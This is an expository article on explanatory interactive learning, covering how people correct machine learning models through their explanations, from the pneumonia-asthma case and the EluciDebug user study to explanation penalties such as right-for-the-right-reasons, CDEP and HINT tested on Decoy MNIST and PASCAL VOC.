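# Correcting machine learning models through their explanations

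## What does it mean to correct a model through its explanation?

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a way of training a machine learning model in which a person sees the model's predictions and explanations and corrects either or both. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. In ordinary supervised training, each example has a label, the right answer, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the labels. In XIL, the person can also say that the reason behind an output is wrong, and the procedure changes the model accordingly. An earlier form of this idea, explanatory debugging, centred on the interface. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* introduced it for end users who want to adjust a system that makes predictions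 on their behalf.

Feedback on a model's reasons is necessary because a model can give correct answers for unsound reasons. A case from hospital medicine has become the standard illustration.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network beat logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up one weighted term per feature. The network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

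The project also tried a system that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. A model with this rule predicts the historical records correctly, but it is dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit, because the hospital would send home patients whose low risk depended on being in hospital.

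The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as deleting the asthma feature and retraining. They rejected the network anyway, because nobody could inspect it for similar faults. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned from this that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a visible negative weight, which a person could set to zero or make positive. This is the simplest form of correction through an explanation, in which the explanation is the weight itself and a person overwrites it.

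A neural network has no single weight for asthma to overwrite. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) retold the asthma case in *Right for the Right Reasons* to motivate a method for correcting such networks. In their version, the outcome is hospital readmission instead of death. They call a model right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem, so a correct prediction based on the asthma pattern is right for the wrong reasons.

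*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) offers another reading of the episode, in which the model was good at predicting what its training data recorded, whether a patient would survive with the usual inpatient care. On this reading, the problem was using the model to predict whether the patient would survive at home, and changing the asthma weight by hand only patched the result. This diagnosis seems fair. It does not count against explanations, since the readable model exposed the mismatch, as the paper acknowledges. But it does mean that a reason is wrong only relative to a task, so whoever corrects a model has to know the task.

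### Shortcuts, confounders and the limits of labels

The asthma rule is an instance of a wider problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a model is trained on pictures of stars, which are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which are always at the top left or bottom right. The model could sort these pictures by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. Test pictures with the same layout can't show which rule it uses, but a picture of a star in a moon's corner can show whether it uses location. The simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used location.

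A confounder is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it, so a model can use it as a shortcut. Location is the confounder in the star pictures, and asthma is the confounder in the pneumonia records. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such features to either real patterns in the world or accidents of data collection, using pictures of landbirds and waterbirds as the example. Waterbirds appear on water more often, so the background can mislead a model that should go by the bird, however carefully someone collects the pictures. A photographer's signature that happens to occur only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. The asthma pattern looks like the first kind, because more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it. The survey also warns that in causal inference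 a confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it prefers to reserve the word for that meaning. Papers on XIL mostly use it for the misleading feature.

Labels cannot repair the damage, as the arithmetic of logistic regression shows. Let *p* be the predicted probability of death, let *y* be 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, and let *x* be 1 if the patient has asthma and 0 if not. For each patient, training changes the asthma weight in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*x*. Suppose an asthma patient survived and the model predicted *p* = 0.05. The label is correct, but the change is proportional to −0.05, so it reinforces the bad reason by moving the already negative weight slightly further in the wrong direction. As *p* approaches zero, so does the change, and the weight stays where it is.

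Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) state in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that feedback on a label can correct a model only where its prediction was wrong. An asthma patient who stayed at home and died would have supplied a label that contradicted the model's prediction. But hospitals routinely admitted these patients, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

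### How a model can show its reasons

Most explanations in this field score each part of an input by how much it influences the prediction. When the scores cover the whole input, such as every pixel of a picture, they form a saliency map. Four kinds of explanation appear repeatedly in this field.

Word weights are the simplest kind of explanation. A basic text classifier stores a number for each word and class, and the explanation lists the numbers that mattered for a given message. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an email sorter that shows users which words separate work mail from personal mail and lets them raise or lower those words' importance. If a colleague writes about baseball, the user might find that "baseball" counts for too little.

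An input gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as each input value changes. A large value marks a word or pixel where a small change would shift the prediction. The method works for any differentiable model, including neural networks. Ross and colleagues show an example from a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. In one post, the classifier sensibly treated "church" as evidence for Christianity, but it also treated "edu" as evidence for atheism, which is not sensible.

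*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's interior. LIME makes many copies of the input with random words or image patches removed, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, LIME might produce a short list in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

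*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) explains an image network's output with a heat map laid over the picture. The method uses the coarse grids in the last convolutional layer, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. In a network that distinguished doctors from nurses, the heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training pictures came from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

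### One turn of the loop

Friedrich and colleagues divide XIL into four steps: select, explain, obtain and revise. The newsgroup posts illustrate these steps. A classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on the posts reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples, partly by relying on the word "Posting". The word has nothing to do with religion, but it appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism group.

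The loop begins when the program selects a post, either at random or by a strategy such as preferring posts on which the model is uncertain. A person can also choose the post. In the second step, the model predicts "atheism", and an explainer such as LIME highlights the words behind the prediction, including "Posting".

The person then responds to the program, agreeing with the label but striking out "Posting". This is an explanation correction, which Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, define for their experiments as the set of components that have a non-zero weight in the explanation and that the user believes are irrelevant. For a picture, the person would mark a region, and the program would store the marks as an annotation mask, a grid of zeros and ones. A person could instead point out what *should* matter. Friedrich and colleagues consider this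 harder, because people can more easily tell that a reason is wrong than say what the right one is. They add that rewarding the right reason does not guarantee that the model stops using the confounder.

The last step is to revise the model. A training procedure cannot use a crossed-out word directly, so the correction has to be converted into a form it can use. One method adds an explanation penalty to the training objective, a term that grows when the model's explanation differs from the mask. Another adds counterexamples to the training data, which are copies of the post with "Posting" replaced and the label unchanged. After retraining, the program selects another post, and the loop repeats until the model is good enough or the limit on questions is reached.

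Correcting a model through its explanations extends active learning, an older method that uses neither explanations nor corrections and is meant for cases where labels are hard to obtain. An active learner starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and selects the examples it expects to gain most from for a person to label. Teso and Kersting object that the person can't see what the model has learned or how their answers affect it. Active learning also has trouble with shortcuts. A learner that selects uncertain examples will tend to pass over those on which a shortcut gives a confident answer, and even if it selected one, the label would agree with the prediction and so wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

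Teso and Kersting sort the possible outcomes of a turn into three cases:

- Right for the right reasons: the prediction and the explanation are both correct, and the person does nothing.
- Wrong for the wrong reasons: the prediction is wrong, and the person supplies the correct label, as in active learning.
- Right for the wrong reasons: the prediction is correct but the explanation is not, and the person supplies an explanation correction.

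Only the last case is new to active learning, and it includes the asthma patient who survives. The scheme has no place for a wrong prediction with a good explanation, because Teso and Kersting hold that the explanation of a wrong prediction is necessarily wrong. This is doubtful for saliency maps. A network could highlight exactly the diseased spot on a leaf and still name the wrong disease, because the map shows where the evidence is but not how the network used it. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) are more careful in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They treat such explanations as wrong without claiming that they must be, and leave learning from them to future work.

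### Two assumptions

Schramowski and colleagues also say that XIL relies on the assumptions that faithful explanations can be computed and that the user's feedback is faithful.

A faithful explanation shows what the prediction is actually based on. Word weights in a simple classifier are faithful almost by definition, since they are the model. LIME and saliency maps only approximate a more complicated model, and they can miss some of its reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of image patches can express that reason, because the tone is everywhere in the image. LIME also samples randomly, so two runs on the same prediction may give different explanations. A person cannot correct a confounder that the explanation leaves out, and wastes effort correcting one that the model does not use. Training could also conceivably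 improve the explanation without changing the model's real reasons.

Even when everyone agrees that a rule is wrong, as in the pneumonia case, the person may not know the right correction. Caruana and colleagues would accept either a zero or a positive weight for asthma. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing models of this kind, removes the asthma effect and calls this a conservative edit, since one could argue that the risk should be higher. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same cause but wanted further investigation before changing either. An ordinary user with a heat map and a few seconds per picture has less to go on than these experts, who can read their model in full.

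Researchers have tested both assumptions, on text classifiers and image networks, on systems that turn questions into database queries, and on language models.

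## What happened when ordinary users corrected a simple text classifier?

Text classifiers are useful for testing whether people can correct a model's reasons, because the reasons are words, which anyone can read and judge. Two studies from the 2000s found that people's knowledge of words can help a classifier, although neither study showed people explanations of the classifier's predictions.

### Teaching a classifier about words

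Raghavan, Madani and Jones, in *InterActive Feature Selection* (2005), added feature feedback to active learning, so that a person labels documents and also says which words are relevant to the task. Eight volunteers judged words one at a time, without seeing any documents first. On average they recognised 65% of the 20 most informative words for a task, while a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found 38%. Judging a word took 2.8 seconds, compared with 14.3 seconds for labelling a document.

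To use these judgements, the researchers multiplied the value of every relevant word by ten. Their classifier was a support vector machine, a linear model whose training favours small weights. A word with values ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so the trained model relies on it more. They measured the result by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of items assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of items in the class that the classifier finds). In a task that separated baseball posts from hockey posts, replaying the volunteers' judgements raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.60 when the classifier had only seven labelled documents. The advantage was limited to this early stage, since with 1,000 labelled documents the classifier reached 0.96 using every word and no advice.

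People can also point to the words that matter in a particular document. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected film reviews in which an annotator had highlighted the phrases that justified a positive or negative label. For each highlighted phrase, a program made a copy of the review without it. Training then required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original, by a set margin. A counterexample, by contrast, changes the irrelevant part of a document.

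With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlighting half the reviews gave 91.7%. In a separate timing test, three of four annotators took roughly twice as long per review when they also highlighted, and the fourth took more than four times as long. One of the researchers highlighted the whole training set, marking more than eight phrases per review, so the gain reflects a diligent expert's work.

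### Early attempts at explanatory debugging

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) at Oregon State University gave 13 students printouts of emails that a program had sorted into folders. Each printout explained the choice of folder with a rule, a list of keywords or a similar email. The students could write any correction on the paper, and they did so freely. Some changed the importance of a word, and others proposed features that the program did not have. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) then built keyword corrections into a working classifier. Its accuracy improved, but its behaviour often fluctuated widely early in training.

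*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email sorter that showed each word's weight as a bar, which users could drag up or down. An earlier algorithm had blended the user's value with its own, which frustrated users because the program did not appear to follow their instructions. The new algorithm set the weight close to the user's value. But the emails contained about 6,000 different words, and changing the weight of one would have had little visible effect, so the program also treated the user's choice of folder for the current email as a new training example.

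Eleven pairs of students tried this sorter for 40 minutes. Kulesza and colleagues found that the average pair got stuck 29 times and filed only 16 messages. In 40% of the times they got stuck, the students did not know which word or message to change. In another 28%, they could not work out how a change would affect the other predictions.

The term "explanatory debugging" comes from *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010). The researchers' program helped people sort transcript segments into categories such as "seeking information", as social scientists do when they analyse interviews. Users could highlight words or punctuation as the reason for a category, and the program turned each highlight into a heavily weighted feature. The researchers tested four versions of the interface on 74 people. One version also displayed the program's confidence in each prediction and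 the proportion of segments in each category. Corrections from users of this version improved F1 by an average of 18% compared with learning from their labels alone, although individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain.

The other three versions brought no significant improvement, and many of their users' corrections did more harm than good. One of the three showed everything the successful version did, plus more detail about the program's rules. The researchers suggest that so many displays may have confused people into giving harmful corrections. Harmful corrections were also a problem in later experiments with feature edits.

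### The principles of EluciDebug

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (2015) drew on these experiences to set out seven principles. It also introduced EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders.

| Principle | Reason | Use in EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound: do not describe the model as simpler than it is | People who understand a system better control it better, and they tend to ignore explanations they distrust | The explanation shows how words and folder sizes produced the prediction |
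| Be complete: do not leave out what the model uses | In an earlier study, people with the most complete explanations understood the system best | A panel lists every word the classifier can use |
| Do not overwhelm | An explanation is useless if people cannot follow it or stop paying attention | The classifier starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | People ignore explanations when they see no benefit in reading them | Users add, remove and reweight words in the explanation itself |
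| Be reversible | Corrections can make predictions worse, and an easy way back encourages people to experiment | An undo button has no limit on steps |
| Always honour feedback | People stop giving feedback to a system that seems to disregard it, as a study of learning thermostats found | Later labels do not dilute a correction |
| Show incremental changes | People learn how a system works through many small corrections, whose effects are easy to miss | Arrows and shading mark every changed prediction and confidence score |

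A complete explanation of a large model is hard to keep simple, so EluciDebug simplifies the model. Showing only the ten most important words from a model that used 10,000 would hide most of it. EluciDebug selects the ten words with the highest information gain, a measure of how much a word's presence reveals about the class, and the classifier ignores all others until the user adds them. In the researchers' preliminary tests, increasing the number to 50 did not improve F1. The short list also addresses the trouble that users of the earlier email sorter had finding the right word among thousands.

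### What happens when a user drags a bar

EluciDebug uses multinomial naive Bayes, a classifier that works by counting words. To score a message for a folder, it starts with the folder's share of the training messages. It then multiplies by the probability of each word in that folder, once for every time the word occurs in the message. The folder with the higher score wins. The probability of a word in a folder is

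(*s* + *n*) / (*S* + *N*)

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages and *s* is a smoothing term. *N* and *S* are the totals of these two quantities over all the words the classifier uses. The smoothing term is usually 1, and it prevents a word that has never occurred in a folder from reducing the whole product to zero. It has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word, so a user who raises it makes the word count for more.

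Suppose the classifier uses ten words, and the training messages in each folder contain 20 occurrences of them in total. "Puck" occurs once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. With every smoothing term at 1, its probability is (1 + 1)/(10 + 20) = 2/30 for hockey and 1/30 for baseball. The ratio is 2, so a single "puck" doubles the odds that a message is about hockey.

The user thinks this is too weak and drags the hockey bar for "puck" up, which raises its smoothing term from 1 to 5. The total *S* for hockey rises from 10 to 14, so the probability becomes (5 + 1)/(14 + 20) = 6/34, or about 0.18. The ratio is now about 5.3, so two occurrences of "puck" in a message multiply the odds by about 28 instead of 4. As a small side effect, the larger denominator lowers the probability of every other word in the hockey folder by about 12%.

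*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) had already used imaginary occurrences in an annotation tool called DUALIST. When a user clicked on a word to assign it to a class, the tool added a fixed number of imaginary occurrences, 50 in the experiments. EluciDebug's bars let users boost some words more than others, which Settles had left for future work.

A fixed boost has less effect as the user labels more messages. Suppose every count in the hockey folder grows tenfold, so that "puck" now accounts for 10 of 200 occurrences. With the same smoothing terms as before, its probability would be 15/214, or 0.07. Without any correction it would be 11/210, or 0.05, so the user's edit would have little effect left.

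EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating the smoothing terms so that the ratios *s*/*n* and *S*/*N* stay constant. In the example, *s* becomes 50 and *S* becomes 140, so the probability is 60/340, the same 0.18 as before. In effect, the correction multiplies the word's observed frequency by a constant, here about 3.5. New labels can still raise or lower the frequency, but they do not weaken the correction. Mistaken corrections also persist, which makes the undo button more important. The rule does not cover words that a user adds before they have occurred in the folder, because *n* is then zero and *s*/*n* is undefined.

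### Thirty minutes with hockey and baseball

The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations or word corrections, in which they could only label messages. The messages came from a hockey newsgroup and a baseball newsgroup. Each classifier started with five labelled messages per sport, and participants could label up to 1,185 more. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

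On average, the EluciDebug group added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. They labelled 47 messages, compared with 182 in the label-only group. Their classifiers finished with an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the label-only group. Each of their actions raised F1 by an average of 0.34 percentage points, about twice the label-only group's 0.16.

The two groups in this comparison differed in how many words their classifiers could use as well as in the kind of feedback they gave, and the difference in words favours EluciDebug. The label-only classifiers always used ten words, which the program selected again after each new label. Participants with EluciDebug could add as many as they wanted, and the averages imply that they ended with about 36.

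When the researchers retrained the classifiers with all the words in the labelled messages, the result reversed. The label-only group's classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the EluciDebug group's. The label-only group had supplied almost four times as many labels, and the retraining discarded the word corrections. This analysis therefore doesn't show how well a classifier would do with both the full vocabulary and the corrections.

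Both groups had half an hour. For a task like this one, where messages are plentiful and almost anyone can label them quickly, labelling was the better use of that time as long as the classifier could use every word. The ten-word limit kept the explanation readable but lowered the label-only group's F1 by 0.17.

Word corrections are more useful when labels are scarce. When the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, the label-only group was never ahead, with either set of words. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a colleague's emails sorted into those about hockey and those about a work project. By the time she has received enough emails to train a classifier, the hockey season may be over. With EluciDebug's approach, she could name the relevant words immediately. But the word tools may discourage people from labelling when they should. Three participants in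 the EluciDebug group labelled nothing, while everyone in the label-only group labelled at least 56 messages.

### What the participants understood

After the task, the researchers tested how well participants understood the classifier. Participants saw three short training messages about swimming and tennis, then predicted how the classifier would sort 12 new messages and explained why. Only the reasons counted towards the score. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the label-only group's 10.4.

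About three quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to either sport, which influence the classifier because they occur in its training messages. The EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the label-only group scored 2.8. But the EluciDebug group could see a list of the classifier's important words during the test. Their score therefore shows that they could read and apply such an explanation, but it is weaker evidence of what they had learned and could remember without it.

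Neither group understood the role of folder size. Most people in both groups answered none of the questions about it correctly. The EluciDebug group averaged 1.8 out of 8 and the label-only group 0.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. EluciDebug displayed the folder sizes in a bar chart beside the words, so a sound and complete explanation did not guarantee that users understood it. Participants with higher scores on the whole test tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

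The experiment provides little evidence about shortcuts. Participants removed an average of 7.4 of the classifier's ten initial words, and some of these may have seemed useful only by chance because the training set had just ten messages. But all the messages came from the same two newsgroups, so a word that distinguished those groups only by coincidence would have kept helping the classifier, and removing it would not have improved the score.

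### Why the method does not carry over to neural networks

EluciDebug works because it uses naive Bayes, a transparent model that users change directly when they move a bar. The program can also recalculate every prediction immediately, since it only needs to update counts and multiply probabilities. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* gives these reasons for using naive Bayes, and leaves open which other models would be suitable or how they would have to change.

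A neural network has no smoothing term for "puck", just as the pneumonia network had no single weight for asthma. Its response to the word depends on many weights, which also affect its response to other words. A program could show the user a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, that approximates the network. But the paper points out that this explanation is less sound because it describes a different model. Editing the tree would also leave the network unchanged. Editing a saliency map has a similar limitation. A program can calculate the map from the network's weights, but erasing part of it does not specify which weights should change or by how much.

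Zaidan and colleagues removed evidence from film reviews by taking out phrases, but evidence is harder to remove from images. In their example, an annotator highlights the crossing lines in a handwritten 8 to show why it is not a 0. Painting those pixels white or black would create new shapes that the classifier might respond to.

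## How does a penalty on wrong reasons change a neural network?

A neural network learns by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the network does on the training data, and each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The explanation penalty adds the correction to this loss as an extra term, so gradient descent can find which weights to change. Most later versions of the penalty adapt the one that Ross and colleagues designed.

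### The three terms of the loss

For one training example, the loss is

−Σₖ *y*ₖ log *p*ₖ + *λ*₁ Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ⱼ Σₖ log *p*ₖ)² + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

The first term, "right answers", is the usual cross-entropy. *p*ₖ is the probability that the network gives to class *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The term is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

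The second term, "right reasons", is the explanation penalty. The annotation mask *A*ⱼ is 1 if the person has marked the input value *x*ⱼ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is an input gradient, here of the log probabilities summed over the classes. Multiplying by the mask removes the gradients for unmarked values, and squaring makes positive and negative gradients count equally.

The third term discourages large weights *θ*ᵢ, as in most neural network training. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the strength of the second and third terms. Training adds up the first two terms over all examples and counts the third once.

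An example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so a person can correct a few examples and leave the rest alone. A mask of all ones shrinks every gradient, which can by itself improve the network's performance on new data.

Ross and colleagues also considered the opposite rule, which would make gradients large for relevant features. They rejected it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because a good model often has small ones. Once a model is confident, a small change in a relevant feature barely alters the predicted probability.

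The penalty discourages the network from using features marked as irrelevant instead of deleting them, because people's masks may be imprecise. Each example has its own mask because a feature that is irrelevant in one context can be relevant in another.

### A worked example

Consider a logistic model with two inputs, a true feature *x*₁ and a decoy *x*₂. Its score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the probability of the first class is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). In the training example, both inputs equal 1 and the first class is correct. The table compares two settings of the weights.

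| | Weights (2, 2) | Weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 4 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Squared penalty on the decoy, before scaling by *λ*₁ | 3.7 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 8 | 16 |
| Probability of the correct class if the decoy changes to −1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The two models give the same score, so the label cannot be used to tell them apart. The third term even slightly favours the model that uses the decoy, because spreading a score over two weights makes the sum of their squares smaller.

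The penalty separates the two models. With two classes, the summed log probabilities are log *p* + log(1 − *p*), and their derivative with respect to the decoy is *w*₂(1 − 2*p*). For the first model this is 2 × (1 − 1.964), or about −1.93, and its square is 3.7. For the second model *w*₂ is zero, so the penalty is zero too. When the decoy changes to −1, the first model's score falls to 0 and its predicted probability to 0.5, while the second model's prediction stays the same.

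Gradient descent would repair the first model by shifting its reliance from the decoy to the true feature. The label term pushes *w*₂, the decoy's weight, up with a force of 0.018, just as it reinforced the asthma weight. With *λ*₁ at 1, the penalty pushes *w*₂ down with a force of about 4. As *w*₂ shrinks, the score falls and the cross-entropy rises, so the label term begins to raise *w*₁, the true feature's weight.

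The penalty is also zero when the model is completely undecided, however large *w*₂ is, because the factor (1 − 2*p*) is zero at *p* = 0.5. Only the label term prevents the model from avoiding the penalty this way, so the penalty must not outweigh that term.

### Coloured pixels and grey squares

Ross and colleagues first tested the penalty on images of five by five pixels, each in one of four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all match and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule alone can classify every image, but the network learned the corner rule whatever its random starting weights.

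When the researchers masked the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the images, but 50 were enough if every training batch included masked examples. With intermediate numbers of masks or penalty strengths, the network often used both rules, so a correction can weaken a shortcut without removing it.

Masks can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. When the masks marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks.

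The second test, Decoy MNIST, has become a standard benchmark for XIL. It adds a grey square to a random corner of each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the square's brightness is 255 minus 25 times the digit, so the brightness reveals the digit. In the test pictures, the brightness is random. A network trained without the penalty reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures. When masks marked the squares for the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same network's result on ordinary MNIST.

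In a third test, the researchers joined measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so that the flower species revealed the diagnosis. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered the unpenalised network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network trained with masks that penalised reliance on those measurements was almost equally accurate with and without them.

In all three tests, the researchers knew what the confounder was and where it appeared, and could mask it exactly. The results show that the penalty works when the corrections are right.

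### Finding another explanation without masks

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for cases where nobody can supply a mask. It trains a network normally, computes its input gradients on the training data, and masks every input value whose gradient is at least some fraction, often two thirds, of the largest one. A second network, trained with this mask, has to rely on different inputs. The method adds the second network's largest gradients to the mask, trains a third network, and continues until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among the networks.

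On the coloured-pixel data, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top row. The third had no valid rule left and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the normal accuracy, although some later networks started using the grey squares again. On the flower and tumour data, later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy.

This procedure does not identify which reasons are wrong, so if the first network had been right for the right reasons, the second would have had to use different ones. An expert still has to recognise a good explanation, but comparing a few trained models may be easier than marking hundreds of examples. Ross and colleagues suggest starting with the examples on which the networks disagree.

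### What the variants constrain

Input gradients are awkward to use for photographs, because a single pixel means little to a person and the relevant evidence usually involves many pixels. Later methods keep the overall form of the loss but replace the input gradients in its second term with another kind of explanation.

Schramowski and colleagues moved the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM computes its heat maps. Their term is

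*λ*₁ Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ · ∂/∂*h*ⱼ Σₖ *c*ₖ log *p*ₖ)²

where *h*ⱼ is a value in that layer and *c*ₖ is a weight that compensates for unequal class sizes. The mask now covers a coarse grid instead of individual pixels. Strictly, this term limits the gradients that go into a Grad-CAM map, while Friedrich and colleagues penalise the finished map.

Schramowski and colleagues tried their version on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which many horse pictures have a source tag in the lower left corner. After correction, the heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected if the test photographs also have the tag, because the network stops using a clue that still helps identify horses in them.

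Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, use influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a change in the training data would change a model. Their penalty is

*λ* Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ · *I*ⱼ · *g*ⱼ)²

where *g*ⱼ is the input gradient from the original penalty. The new factor *I*ⱼ measures how much a change in input value *j* would alter the way this example updates the weights. A full influence function also accounts for the curvature of the loss. Shao and colleagues leave this out because they mainly want to know which change to the example would alter the model most. The result is large for a pixel that both affects the prediction and shapes what the network learns.

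Their masks can mark relevant places with −1 as well as irrelevant ones with 1, and they describe the loss as favouring the relevant places. But the published formula squares the whole product, so −1 and 1 have the same effect and the loss cannot favour either.

Shao and colleagues tested the influence penalty on images of horses and dogs from PASCAL VOC. When they scrambled the region with the source tag, the uncorrected network scored 71%, a network with the original gradient penalty 81%, and one with the influence penalty 84%. They also scrambled everything except the tag region, which should leave a network that ignores the tag scoring little better than chance (50%). The gradient penalty lowered the score from 74% to 65%, but the network with the influence penalty scored 76%, so it could apparently still use the tag.

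The influence penalty did better on photographs of diseased leaves. It lowered accuracy from 70% to 51% on images with only the background intact and raised it from 50% to 62% on images with only the leaf intact.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise groups of features with a method called CDEP. It relies on contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of inputs through the network and splits the final score into the group's contribution, *β*, and everything else. The penalty is

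*λ* Σ |*β*(*S*) − *t*(*S*)|

summed over the groups *S* that the person has marked, where *t*(*S*) is the contribution the group should have. For a confounder the target is zero. In the logistic example, the decoy contributes 2 to the first model's score and 0 to the second's.

Because CDEP uses groups, it can express corrections that a mask cannot. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and inverted the colours in the test pictures. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a mask cannot cover one without covering the other. But a single pixel carries only colour, while a shape needs several, so the researchers penalised the contributions of individual pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the input-gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so CDEP only partly removed the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, where a mask is sufficient, the gradient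 penalty reached 99.0% and CDEP 97.2%.

HINT, a method for systems that answer questions about pictures, rewards right reasons instead of penalising wrong ones. Asked what colour some bananas are, such a system may answer "yellow" even when the picture shows green ones. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used records of which parts of a blurred picture people had uncovered in order to answer a question. From these records they ranked the regions of each picture by importance to people. They also computed each region's importance to the network, *α*, from the gradient of the correct answer's score. Their loss is

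Σ |*α*(*r*′) − *α*(*r*)| + *λ* × (loss on the answers)

where the sum covers every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. Because the loss compares ranks, nobody has to say how large a gradient should be, which was one of Ross and colleagues' objections to rewarding relevant features. Friedrich and colleagues use a simpler version, the squared difference between a Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant region.

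The human records covered about 6% of the training data. On a test whose common answers differ from those in the training data, HINT scored 46.7%, about 7 points more than the same system without it.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried aligning the system's attention with the human rankings. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each region contributes to the next stage of the network. The weights moved closer to the human rankings, but the system relied on common answers as much as before. The later layers could still make no use of what the attention passed to them, whereas the gradient depends on the whole path from region to answer.

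### Choosing the strength and paying the cost

A penalty that is too weak leaves the shortcut in place, and one that is too strong stops the network from learning the task. Developers normally choose the penalty's strength by checking accuracy on held-out data. But if those data contain the same confounder as the training data, this check can favour a penalty that is too weak.

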